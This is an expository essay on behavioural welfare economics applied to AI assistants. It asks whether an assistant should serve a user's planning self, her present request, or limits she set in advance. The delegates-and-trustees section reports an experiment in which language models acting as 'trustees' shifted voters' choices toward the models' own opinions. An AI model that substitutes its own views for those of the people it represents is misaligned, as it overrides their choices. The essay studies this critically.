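But this argument would also count against ordinary impatience, because the discount factor δ also depends only on dates. Economists who use the long-run criterion usually keep δ anyway. They can reply that δ never makes Sunday's self disagree with Saturday's. That is a good reply, but it relies on the argument from disagreement, so the fact that a preference depends only on dates isn't enough to show that it is mistaken.

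The user can also know more at the moment of choice than she did when she planned. On Saturday she knows how tired she is and how much she wants to see the film. Maxted accepts that the long-run view may be unsatisfactory if the current self can judge her immediate preferences better than a distant self can.

The planner may also share the chooser's mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a β below 1 could describe someone who is too optimistic about what crisps do to her health. She would buy the same bags in the shop as a present-biased person, but she would also choose them when planning a week ahead. An assistant that consulted her planner would get the same mistaken answer, and accurate health information would help her more.

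### Regret

People often say they wish they had resisted, which seems to show that they accept the planner's standard themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite less direct evidence from Gruber and Mullainathan, who found in Canadian survey data that higher local cigarette taxes increased happiness. That would be surprising if smokers were already buying exactly as many cigarettes as was good for them.

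Regret is less reliable evidence of a mistake than it seems, because it comes after the pleasure is over. A person who eats a bag of crisps that gives her 6 units of pleasure and does 5 units of harm to her health has chosen well by the planner's standard. The next day, the pleasure is over and the harm is still to come. If she now gives little weight to past pleasures, she will regret the choice even though her planner approved of it.

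Regrets can also favour the momentary chooser. Bernheim observes that people near the end of their lives tend to regret working too hard and spending too little time with their families. He wonders whether economists who recommend the long-run criterion are "successful workaholics" who think everyone else should be more like them. He accepts that addiction is a problem, because there is independent evidence about what it does to the brain, but he objects to extending that judgement to every case in which someone changes her plans.

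Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that never overrules a person's choices. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. This standard can't rank working on the report against the film, because the user chooses work when asked on Sunday and the film when asked on Saturday. An economist can leave the question open, but an assistant has to either move the report or leave it where it is. Defenders of the long-run criterion can fairly say that their standard gives an answer.

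### Duties of an adviser

The law offers a precedent for serving the planner. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards a person who relies on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building AI systems that fulfil such duties. The designer establishes the setting and whom the system serves, assesses those people's best interests, and then designs the system to pursue those interests with appropriate care. The assessment includes deciding whether to discount future rewards, and by how much.

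Lawyers understand a fiduciary's loyalty either as following the client's directions (the obedience model) or as using discretion on the client's behalf (the best-interests model). Benthall and Shekman adopt the best-interests model because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. One of their examples is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident.

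People's inconsistency over time makes it hard to infer from their behaviour what they really want, and Benthall and Shekman suggest that correcting it may be a useful role for a fiduciary adviser. They cite Julia Puaschunder, who argues that a fiduciary handling people's data may have a duty to make such corrections and perhaps to be more patient than the people it serves. Benthall and Shekman describe how a system could do this by learning what a user values while assuming one level of patience, then making recommendations as if she were more patient.

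The long-run criterion supports correcting a user's inconsistency, but not adding patience. Setting β to 1 gives her the weights she already uses when nothing is immediate, whereas raising δ gives her weights she has never had. The impatient but consistent user described earlier always wanted to write the report in week 4, but an adviser that raised her δ to 1 would have her write it in week 1.

The law sometimes goes further than either correction. Under the prudent investor rule, American trustees follow standard portfolio theory, and they don't necessarily have to sell a company's shares because a beneficiary objects to the company politically. Such a rule is easier to accept when the adviser has a narrow job. Benthall and Shekman stress that fiduciary duties apply only within a particular role. A general-purpose assistant that handles a user's work, meals and savings has no single role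 to limit what counts as that user's best interests.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar question about whether representatives should act as delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or as trustees, who vote for what seems best for their constituents. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both roles on language models in *From Delegates to Trustees*.

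GPT-4o wrote profiles of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models that have since been replaced by newer ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on policy proposals for each voter. As delegates, the models predicted how the voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter at different times, and a formula combined those estimates into a vote.

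Fulay and colleagues used two formulas to combine a model's scores for each option. The first took scores from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods and discounted the later scores. The second took a weighted average of one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers could therefore set how much the future counted, but the models estimated what the future would be like.

Some proposals concerned five topics on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Others, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration, were contested. The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without giving it a voter to represent. On the contested proposals, these default views tended to be liberal, and the models' votes moved towards these views when the models acted as trustees with a strong emphasis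 on the long term.

| Model | Votes matching its default view, as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The shift was largest for Republican profiles, whose votes on contested proposals matched the models' views 19 percent of the time under delegates and nearly 62 percent under trustees, while the match rate for Democrats fell from 92 to 86 percent. Votes for people earning under $50,000 also moved much more than votes for those earning over $100,000.

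On the settled topics, trustees usually came closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, and Republican profiles' agreement with expert opinion rose from 68 to 87 percent. The gain was 17 points for Claude Sonnet but 4 for Claude Haiku. GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts on average, mainly because its answers about tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

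These gains are hard to interpret, because every model's default view on the settled topics already matched the experts'. A trustee that reasoned carefully about a voter's interests would have moved towards the experts, but so would one that ignored the voter and voted for its own opinion. The results on the contested proposals suggest that at least some of the movement came from models voting for their own opinions.

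The experiment also doesn't compare a planner with a momentary chooser. A voter who opposes immigration presumably opposes it both a week before the election and on the day, so a trustee that votes the other way overrules both of her selves. And because the profiles were imaginary, nobody can know whether these voters would have accepted the trustee's judgement. The results do show that telling a model to consider someone's long-term interests leaves it to decide what those interests are, and that its own opinions can influence the answer.

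### What developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the model's behaviour, says Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. One test it sets for a user's reliance on Claude is whether she would endorse that reliance on reflection, which is close to the planner's standard. But if she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, the constitution says Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

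The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on autonomy. They describe the assistant as a tool for empowering people, aim to give users as much autonomy as safety allows, and forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda.

Respect for autonomy doesn't settle the case of the report, however, because the user exercised her autonomy on both Saturday and Sunday. Concern for her long-term well-being favours Sunday's instruction, but only if the assistant is right about why she changed her mind.

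### Whose standard?

The main objection to serving the planner is that it is paternalistic. If a user wants to spend Saturday at the cinema, her assistant seems to have no business stopping her. Defenders reply that the assistant is applying the user's own standard. *Optimal sin taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006) deals with goods that people may consume too much of "by their own reckoning". Similarly, an assistant can defend Sunday's plan without judging whether reports matter more than films.

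That leaves two practical worries, which O'Donoghue and Rabin discuss in their 2005 article. One is that a policy meant to help people who make mistakes will harm people who don't. They answer that a mild measure can help the first group a lot and harm the second very little. Suppose the government adds a tax of 0.2 a bag to the crisps that cost 5 a bag in all, and returns the money to consumers. A person with no present bias stops buying only the bags worth between 5 and 5.2 to her, so she loses at most 0.2 on each. A person with a β of 1/2 stops buying the bags worth between 2.5 and 2.6, and gains at least 2.4 on each. An assistant that asked one extra question before moving the report might have a similar effect.

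The other worry is that outsiders don't know what each person wants. For this reason, O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that the best policy will almost never tell people what to do and will seldom ban anything. So two of the criterion's leading defenders are far from recommending that anyone simply overrule the momentary chooser. An assistant may know far more about its user than a government knows about its citizens, so it has a better chance of being right. But that knowledge helps only if it is about what she wants, not what the assistant would want in her place.

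O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose a way to let the planner decide whether the tax applies. The government would tax crisps by default but sell licences exempting the buyer from future tax. If people knew exactly how much they would enjoy the crisps, a licence costing one cent would be enough, because only those whose planners wanted crisps would buy one. An assistant could do something similar by asking on Sunday whether the user wants to be able to change her mind on Saturday.

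If the assistant has asked the user what she wants, it can truthfully say that it is applying her standard. If it has to guess, that claim is weaker, because its own views may influence the guess and because, as critics of the "inner rational agent" argue, she may have no consistent set of wishes to discover.

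## The case for serving the person who is asking now

An assistant that refuses to move the report can claim to be acting for the user only if her Saturday request is a mistake by her own standards. Many behavioural economists treat contradictory choices as a sign of error, work out what the person would have chosen without the error, and count that as what she truly wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends this method, calls it preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the method assumes a consistent chooser inside each person, and that nobody has found one. If they are right, Sunday's wishes are no more authentic than Saturday's, and the person asking now has a much better claim on the assistant.

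### The argument against an inner chooser

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just received a mug is hardly a reason to value it twice as much, so the difference seems irrational. But it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

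Some economists hope to answer such questions by "purifying" people's preferences of errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to pick whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the layout that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves".

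Suppose a cafeteria customer called Joe takes cream cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. His choices don't reveal which he judges to be better. Thaler and Sunstein would therefore have the cafeteria's director consider what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Those choices can guide her only if they stay the same whatever the layout. So she must assume that Joe has the capacity to rank cake and fruit consistently, but that limited attention or willpower keeps him from using it. Infante and colleagues call this capacity the inner rational agent and describe the rest of Joe's psychology as a shell around it. They accept that no economist thinks people are literally built like this, but they argue that purification, the attempt to work out what people would choose without such limits, treats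 them as if they were.

Psychologists can explain Joe's choices without assuming any such capacity. Whichever food is more prominent, the cake or the fruit, gets more of his attention, so its good points influence him more. Calling one of his two choices correct adds nothing to this explanation. The popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't establish that there is an inner agent either. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to support the fast one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

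Defenders of purification could reply that a perfect reasoner would choose consistently, even if no real person does. Infante and colleagues test this by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has the willpower to choose fruit if those facts show it is better. But they may not show this, because nobody knows of a formula that combines health and pleasure into a single score. SuperReasoner would then still feel Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and he could follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning. He could also pick one food arbitrarily and stick to it just to be consistent, but the director would learn nothing about Joe from that.

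The argument still allows that some choices are mistakes. Some households compare complicated tariffs for the same energy and end up with a supplier that charges them more. Infante and colleagues accept that this is an error because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no such ranking for cake and fruit.

### Is weighting the present an error?

Most of these examples concern how options look rather than when they arrive. An argument about timing depends on which part of the user's behaviour it refers to.

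A naive user falsely believes that she will write the report next Saturday, much as someone might believe that an expensive tariff is cheap. In the example of the four Saturdays, this mistake accounted for 8 of the 10 points she lost. A SuperReasoner with her tastes would foresee her own delays and avoid losing those 8 points, so the critique gives an assistant no reason to leave the user's false belief uncorrected.

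The other two points are harder to call a mistake. Even a user who foresees everything waits from the first Saturday to the second. Unlimited self-control would let her act on her conclusion about whether to wait, but it wouldn't settle what she should conclude. Thaler and Sunstein list lack of self-control as an error, which assumes that the planner's conclusion is right.

Infante and colleagues compare purification with the more open paternalism of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child isn't mistaken to want chocolate, which is pleasant. The user's wish to see the film is similar. The earlier argument for treating every self's present alike may be a good reason to prefer the planner's weights. But it rests on a view about how to value one's own future, and a user who rejects that view hasn't miscalculated.

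Infante and colleagues suggest that economists see errors here because of the way they build models. They add a term for some psychological influence to the standard theory of rational choice. This often improves their predictions, but it can also tempt them to think that removing the term would reveal what people really want. One such method is meant to help doctors choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using her inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. It estimates how far her choices depart from the standard theory of risk, then recalculates them without the departure. The patient chose as if she had misjudged the probabilities, but the survey gave her the probabilities, and she presumably believed them.

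The long-run criterion treats β in the same way. A user with a β of 1/2 acts on Saturday as if the report's later benefit were 5 instead of 10, but she needn't believe that it is 5. Setting β to 1 therefore corrects her behaviour without correcting any belief.

Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor who uses such a method as a convenient way to reconcile conflicting answers, since someone has to choose a treatment. An assistant could likewise plan with β set to 1 when its user is unavailable. But on Saturday she is available, and the assistant couldn't honestly tell her that it was refusing her request in order to give her what she really wanted.

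Failures of self-control that people themselves acknowledge are harder for the critics to explain away. Infante and colleagues allow that a model that divides a person into a far-sighted and a short-sighted system may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They are more sceptical when economists apply it to everyday inconsistencies. For example, Fudenberg and Levine explain why students avoid risk in laboratory experiments by supposing that the students have deliberately limited their access to cash.

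### Opportunity instead of welfare

Robert Sugden has proposed a standard under which a person should have the opportunity, whenever she faces a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences she then wants to act on. Applying it doesn't require anyone to find her true preferences. By this standard, more options are better for her, whether or not her choices are consistent.

Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, tells a story much like the report's. On a Friday in summer he reads that the next day will be sunny, and he plans to clean the patio and weed the flower beds. On Saturday the sunshine makes him want to be by the sea, so he drives to the coast and orders crab sandwiches at a café. The proprietor has plenty because she read the same forecast, expected people to come on impulse, and prepared for a preference he didn't yet have.

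Sugden also describes an imaginary economy in which people care more about wine when it is time to drink it than they did when they made their plans. In period 1, they give wine a weight of 1/4 and everything else 3/4. In period 2, those weights are reversed. If everyone trades expecting their tastes to stay the same, half of everything is left for period 2. A unit of wine then costs 1/3 of a unit of other goods in period 1 and 3 units in period 2. A merchant who foresees the change can make money by ignoring people's plans and storing wine to sell them in period 2. Sugden thinks people have reason to value this feature of markets, although it serves their doers and not their planners.

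Sugden's reason is that the user is one continuing person who regards the choices of all her momentary doers as her own, rather than a planner controlling unruly doers or a series of rival selves. In *Opportunity and preference learning*, he describes her attitude to her future preferences as simply leaving future decisions to her future self. She can still deliberate or try to develop better tastes, but she doesn't need an earlier self's permission to change her mind.

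An assistant that followed this standard would put the report in the calendar on Sunday, as she asked. It might also notice that the film was selling out and make sure she could still get a seat. On Saturday it could truthfully warn her that she was likely to postpone again, but it would then move the report as she said. It wouldn't need to know whether she was present-biased, had a headache or had learned something new. This is an advantage because her two instructions don't reveal which is true. The standard also suits an assistant's role of acting for someone else. Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices depend on context may still want those who act for them to respect those choices.

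The drawback is that she may end up with an outcome none of her selves wanted, as the naive user does when she postpones the report three times. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, accepts this kind of consequence. He values the opportunity to take a series of individually reasonable steps, even if they lead to a clear loss. An assistant that considered only opportunity would have served the naive user well by Sugden's standard but left her 10 points worse off by the planner's.

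Sugden's standard also gives no value to the opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities. The economist Christian Schubert objected that many people want such restrictions. In reply, Sugden concedes that some do, for instance to protect themselves from passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products, and that his standard may need amending for them. But he considers these cases exceptional. He also says he designed the standard for public policy, so it doesn't imply that a private decision to limit one's own choices is wrong. In a competitive market, companies will sell such limits to people who want them, and will also sell ways to escape them.

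The exceptions are probably more common among an assistant's users than in the economy as a whole. A shopper who buys different snacks on different days usually hasn't asked anyone to stop her, but a user who tells her assistant on Sunday to make sure she writes the report has asked for something close to that. She may therefore be one of the people for whom Sugden admits his standard is incomplete.

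### Replies on behalf of the planner

Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that he really prefers fruit to cake, at least in this case.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about life's small pleasures. He values sticking to resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. In the cafeteria he weighs all this up and chooses cake. Later, in front of the mirror, he pays more attention to his waistline and regrets it. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. So his regrets don't show in which situation he weighed things correctly. Asking him which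 situation best reflects his true self doesn't help either, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

Hausman also suggests measuring people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that even two reasonable methods can disagree. For some pairs of options, people pick one when choosing between them but put a higher price on the other when valuing each separately, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

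This rejoinder works well if Joe thinks that today is a day for cake, but less well for someone who says, while ordering the cake, that she shouldn't. Her judgement when she orders agrees with her judgement in front of the mirror, so nobody has to choose between them. An assistant could look for this difference on Saturday by asking the user whether she thinks moving the report is a good idea. If she says it isn't but she can't face the work, she is reporting a failure of self-control. If she says she has worked hard all week and deserves a day off, she is disagreeing with her Sunday self. Infante and colleagues' argument gives the assistant a much better reason to move the report for the second user than for the first.

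A defender of purification can also avoid making claims about psychology. A person's purified preferences could be the ones she would have if her attitudes were made consistent with as few changes as possible. Similarly, an editor can correct a contradiction in a manuscript without supposing that a perfect version exists in the author's head. Suppose the user intends to finish the report this week, knows that Saturday is her only chance, and plans to spend Saturday at the cinema. Her intentions conflict regardless of the mental process that produced them.

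But she could remove the conflict by giving up either the film or the aim of finishing this week. Each takes only one change, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. The assistant could break the tie with outside evidence, for example that people usually do better when they meet their deadlines. It would then be relying on its general beliefs about what is good for people, as the models seemed to rely on their own opinions when they voted as trustees. And if she drops this week's deadline when she wakes up on Saturday, her attitudes that morning no longer conflict.

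*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics: an impossibility result* gives a more general reason for such difficulties. Purification requires a person's true preferences to be the same in every context. Consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the best judges of their own good, requires those preferences to match what she chooses in each context. If her choices change with the context, an economist can't keep both principles. Economists usually keep the first, which is hard to justify when the behaviour itself varies. The paper's conclusion is only that a general method for finding true preferences might be impossible, which doesn't rule out good evidence in particular cases.

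In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) say that economists should be open about the values they rely on. They propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, in which a person's choice has full authority only if she knows about any irrelevant influences on it. In *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, Lecouteux traces the whole dispute to different conceptions of the self.

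### Judging welfare without ranking the selves

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) agrees that most versions of purification fail. A person's hidden true preferences must be either preferences she has now or ones she would have under better conditions. If she has them now, every inconsistent choice she makes goes against her own judgement, which is hard to believe. If she would have them only under better conditions, they may have little to do with her present interests. For example, a person who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books.

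Thoma starts instead from people's desires for particular features of their options, such as health or taste. People combine these desires into a preference when they have to choose. The desires may be too vague to determine how much taste is worth giving up for better health, so a person can weigh them differently on two occasions without being wrong either time.

This gives Thoma a way to defend Bernheim and Rangel's standard, which leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict. The standard distinguishes the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the layout of a counter or the day on which someone asks. An economist discards any choices that clearly involve a mistake, then uses the rest to compare the options. Infante and colleagues object that the standard still counts only the preferences that survive a change of circumstances. Thoma answers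 that a preference that survives shows that the person's desires clearly favour one option, while a reversal suggests that those desires don't settle which option to choose.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard cannot rank two options when a person's choice between them reverses, and present bias consists of such reversals. In the earlier crisps example, the standard can rank buying against not buying except for bags worth between 2.5 and 5 to the shopper, the only bags for which her present bias makes a difference.

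Discarding mistaken choices helps with some of the user's delays. On Bernheim's later test, as Thoma describes it, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information she has, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The naive user's second postponement could count. She expects to write the report in week 3, although last week's delay gives her reason for doubt, and she would work at once if she knew that waiting meant week 4. Her first postponement doesn't count, because she would still want to wait if she foresaw everything. So discarding mistakes doesn't settle whether it is better for her to work in week 1, as she wanted on Sunday, or in week 2.

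If neither week is clearly better for her, the assistant has little reason to refuse her request for the sake of her welfare. People normally expect a later instruction to replace an earlier one, which favours the person asking now, unless she said on Sunday that a later instruction shouldn't replace this one.

The assistant could also help her compare the two points of view before she decides. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, recommend making people aware of more of the contexts in which they might view a choice, instead of picking one context as the right one. On Saturday, the assistant might remind her why she wanted the report finished. On Sunday, it might ask her to imagine a free Saturday with a good film on.

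### Preferences as a target for AI

Some AI researchers have similar doubts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common view that an AI system should aim to satisfy human preferences. They argue that preferences don't capture everything people mean by their values, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected could agree on.

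On this approach, the question about the report is what a good assistant does when someone changes her instructions. A secretary would normally move the appointment, while a writing coach might be expected to argue. This avoids deciding which self is the real one, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved for a general-purpose assistant, which may be both secretary and coach to the same user on the same morning.

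In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study preferences that change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. They note that models of self-control assume that the right course is already clear. That assumption may hold for a smoker who wants to quit, but it may not for a user who has come to care less about her job. They compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when preferences change. Each either lets the system influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful.

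The case for obeying the momentary chooser is also weaker if the assistant can influence what she asks for. Thaler and Sunstein complain about a cinnamon-bun stand at Chicago's O'Hare Airport whose baking smell draws in travellers on their way to buy fruit and yoghurt. Sugden replies that the smell is just a nudge, and is objectionable only if one has already decided that the travellers' planners are right. An assistant that has talked to its user all week could influence her far more precisely than a smell can. If it shows her the film's trailer on Saturday morning and she then asks it to move the report, it has helped to produce the instruction it follows.

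## The case for enforcing limits the user set in advance

A user has a weaker claim on the assistant when she makes a request that she told it in advance to ignore. Suppose that on Sunday she tells her assistant to keep Saturday free for working on a report, and to refuse if she later asks to move the work. On the third position, the assistant should refuse. It needs to know what she arranged and whether the arrangement covers this Saturday, but it doesn't have to decide whether she is present-biased or which of her selves is wiser.

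A limit the user sets in advance is what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management*, describes people who put the alarm clock across the room so they have to get up to turn it off. He had also heard of a company dining room where staff order lunch at 9:30 or 10 a.m., soon after breakfast, and can get nothing else at lunchtime.

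Thomas Schelling came to study self-control through his work on bargaining between governments, as Fontaine (2024) recounts in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*. In a 1956 essay, Schelling imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can see that a higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth to him, so she has no reason to hold out for one. Schelling later applied the same tactic to people's dealings with their future selves. The tactic works only if the other party expects the commitment to hold. If a user knows that her assistant gives way at the third request, the limit she set won't restrain her, because she can ask three times.

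### Asking someone to refuse you

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes these conflicts from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a late film usually makes sure her hotel room has a television. Someone with a self-control problem expects the same but asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Schelling thinks that nobody inside such a person referees between the two selves, the job Thaler and Shefrin gave to the planner.

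Schelling imagines a patient who is allergic to anaesthetic and needs an operation. Before witnesses, she signs a request that the surgeons carry on however strongly she later begs them to stop. Schelling expects the surgeons to carry out the signed request, because by the time anyone could punish them, the pain will have passed and the self who signed will be back in charge and grateful. A 1984 article of his discusses a related case, in which a pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she asks for it then.

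But Schelling doubts that the earlier self should always win. His lecture opens with a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab, who has just lost a leg to the whale, begs his crew not to cauterise the stump, but they hold him down. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the crew afterwards. Then he began to question whether those thanks would show that the crew were right. If someone hurts another person to save my life, my gratitude doesn't make it right, and the Ahab who gives thanks is likewise no longer the one in pain. If the crew told him that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might take back his thanks for fear of encouraging them.

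Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against years of life, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another's survival. He says he is "taking sides" when he supports the crew. He also notices that he isn't impartial about people who won't get out of bed, since he writes only when he is awake.

Schelling does not think it helps to ask which self is authentic. A patient in great pain may plead every night to be allowed to die and say every day at noon that she is glad nobody listened. The night may exaggerate her despair, or by day she may forget how bad the night was. Schelling says both selves can be authentic, and then the problem is how to treat them fairly. He mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to side with whichever self plans ahead, because the other is usually absorbed in the current episode. That would favour the Sunday user, though it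 seems odd to give her more authority just because she had time to plan.

An assistant that enforces a limit the user set in advance also takes sides between her earlier and later selves. Its defence is that she chose the side herself, knowing that she would later disagree. By setting a limit, she tells the assistant what to do if she changes her mind. She doesn't do this when she only states a plan, such as saying on Sunday that she wants to write the report on Saturday.

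People can say in advance, with some precision, how they want others to treat a later request. The National Partnership for Women & Families' *Pain Medications Preference Scale* (2023) lets a pregnant woman do this for pain relief before labour. A woman at −3 would rather avoid medication but wants it as soon as she asks, so her companions shouldn't suggest it or try to talk her out of it. At −5 she wants more strongly to avoid it but will accept it if labour is long or difficult. If she asks, her companions should first interpret the request as a need for more help. At 0 they should do whatever she wants at the time. These preferences guide her companions, but a birth plan gives doctors no right to act against her present will. An assistant could use a similar scale beforehand to find out whether a user who says "make sure I write the report" wants a reminder, an argument or a refusal.

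Schelling points out that American law rarely enforces limits people set on themselves. Someone can check into a weight-loss camp, but its managers must let her out when she asks, even if she paid them to keep her. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to herself can cancel it whenever she likes. Schelling imagines contracts without this way out. If a client screamed to be released, an inspector would check whether she was ill or merely wanted a cigarette.

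He is unsure whether such contracts would do more good than harm. One danger is that the wrong self acts first, as if Mr Hyde could oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. A user could tell her assistant on a lazy Saturday never to schedule work at weekends again. If the assistant enforced whichever limit came first, it could serve the momentary chooser against the planner. It would need a rule about when a user can set limits, for example only when nothing immediate is at stake.

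Circumstances can also change. A smoker who has arranged to pay a fine for every cigarette may learn that she is terminally ill and might as well smoke. Schelling worries most that other people may force someone into a "voluntary" restriction. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a woman convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. Schelling concludes that binding vows are worth trying cautiously, and that they are least dangerous when the government doesn't enforce them.

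Some refusals involve an easier choice between selves. Schelling (1980) describes a person who must suffer five minutes of severe pain before she can stop it by pressing a button. If she presses it, the ordeal starts again the next day, and every day after that until she endures a full thirty minutes. Schelling would want a friend to disconnect the button, and he hopes he would disconnect it himself if he could, even during the pain. Procrastination is a mild version of this, because a user who avoids work on Saturday will still have to do it the week after.

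### Why a forecast is not enough

A truthful forecast is less intrusive than a refusal, but it can do harm when the pleasure is immediate. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's film coupon example, the naive person sees the film worth 8 and the sophisticated person sees the one worth 3, while an unbiased person would wait for the one worth 13. The table shows how the two biased people compare today's film with waiting when β is 1/2.

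| Saturday | Today's film | Waiting, as the naive person sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated person sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 2.5 (half of 5) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 4 (half of 8) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (half of 13) | 6.5 (half of 13) |

Both would give in on the third Saturday, but only the sophisticated person foresees it. She knows that if she waits on the second Saturday, she will see the film worth 8, and if she waits on the first, she will see the one worth 5.

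A sophisticated person, who foresees her own present bias, may give in now because she expects to give in later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this unwinding and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Each player expects the other to cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. They show that even a very small present bias can greatly harm a sophisticated person when rewards are immediate. Suppose a reward grows by 10 percent a week for twenty weeks and β, the weight she gives to later rewards relative to immediate ones, is 0.9. Next week's reward is always worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so if she expects to give in next week, she gives in now. She therefore takes the reward in the first week, when it is about a sixth of its final size. A naive person with the same β waits until week 19 and loses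 only 9 percent.

An assistant can prevent this by offering a lock along with the forecast. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated user values a guaranteed seat at the best film at 6.5 and that day's film at 3, so she would accept the lock. She would also accept it on the second Saturday, when that day's film is worth 5 to her, but she would refuse it on the third.

This also weakens the complaint that a lock sacrifices later selves to an earlier one. Without a lock, the user spends the coupon in the first week and leaves nothing for her later selves. With the lock, her third-Saturday self can at least look forward to the best film. She would like to break the lock and take the 8, but she still has a coupon only because of the lock. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) gives conditions under which the plan that a person's first self prefers is better for all her selves.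 The problem must involve enough separate decisions, and in some applications three are enough.

### Commitment against flexibility

The films had fixed values, but a user who sets a limit on Sunday doesn't know everything that will happen by Saturday. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) analyse this problem for a person deciding how much to spend and save. She wants to keep her options open because she expects to learn something about her needs later, but she also wants to restrict them because she expects to be tempted. They look for the best set of options for her to leave open.

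The report example illustrates the trade-off. As before, the user gives up leisure worth 6 if she writes the report on an ordinary Saturday, the later benefit is 10, and β is 1/2. Suppose also that she may wake up ill, in which case the loss from working is 20, and that if she doesn't write the report on Saturday she never will. Without a limit, she takes every Saturday off and gets 0. She could instead ask the assistant to lock the calendar, or to charge her an immediate penalty worth 2 to her if she doesn't work.

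| Arrangement | Ordinary Saturday | Ill on Saturday | Average if ill 10% of the time | Average if ill 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock | 4 | −10 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Penalty of 2 | 4 | −2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

These totals use the planner's weights. The lock is worth having only if the chance of illness is below about 29 percent. The penalty does better because it is large enough that she works on an ordinary Saturday, when working feels like a loss of 1, but small enough that she pays it when she is ill.

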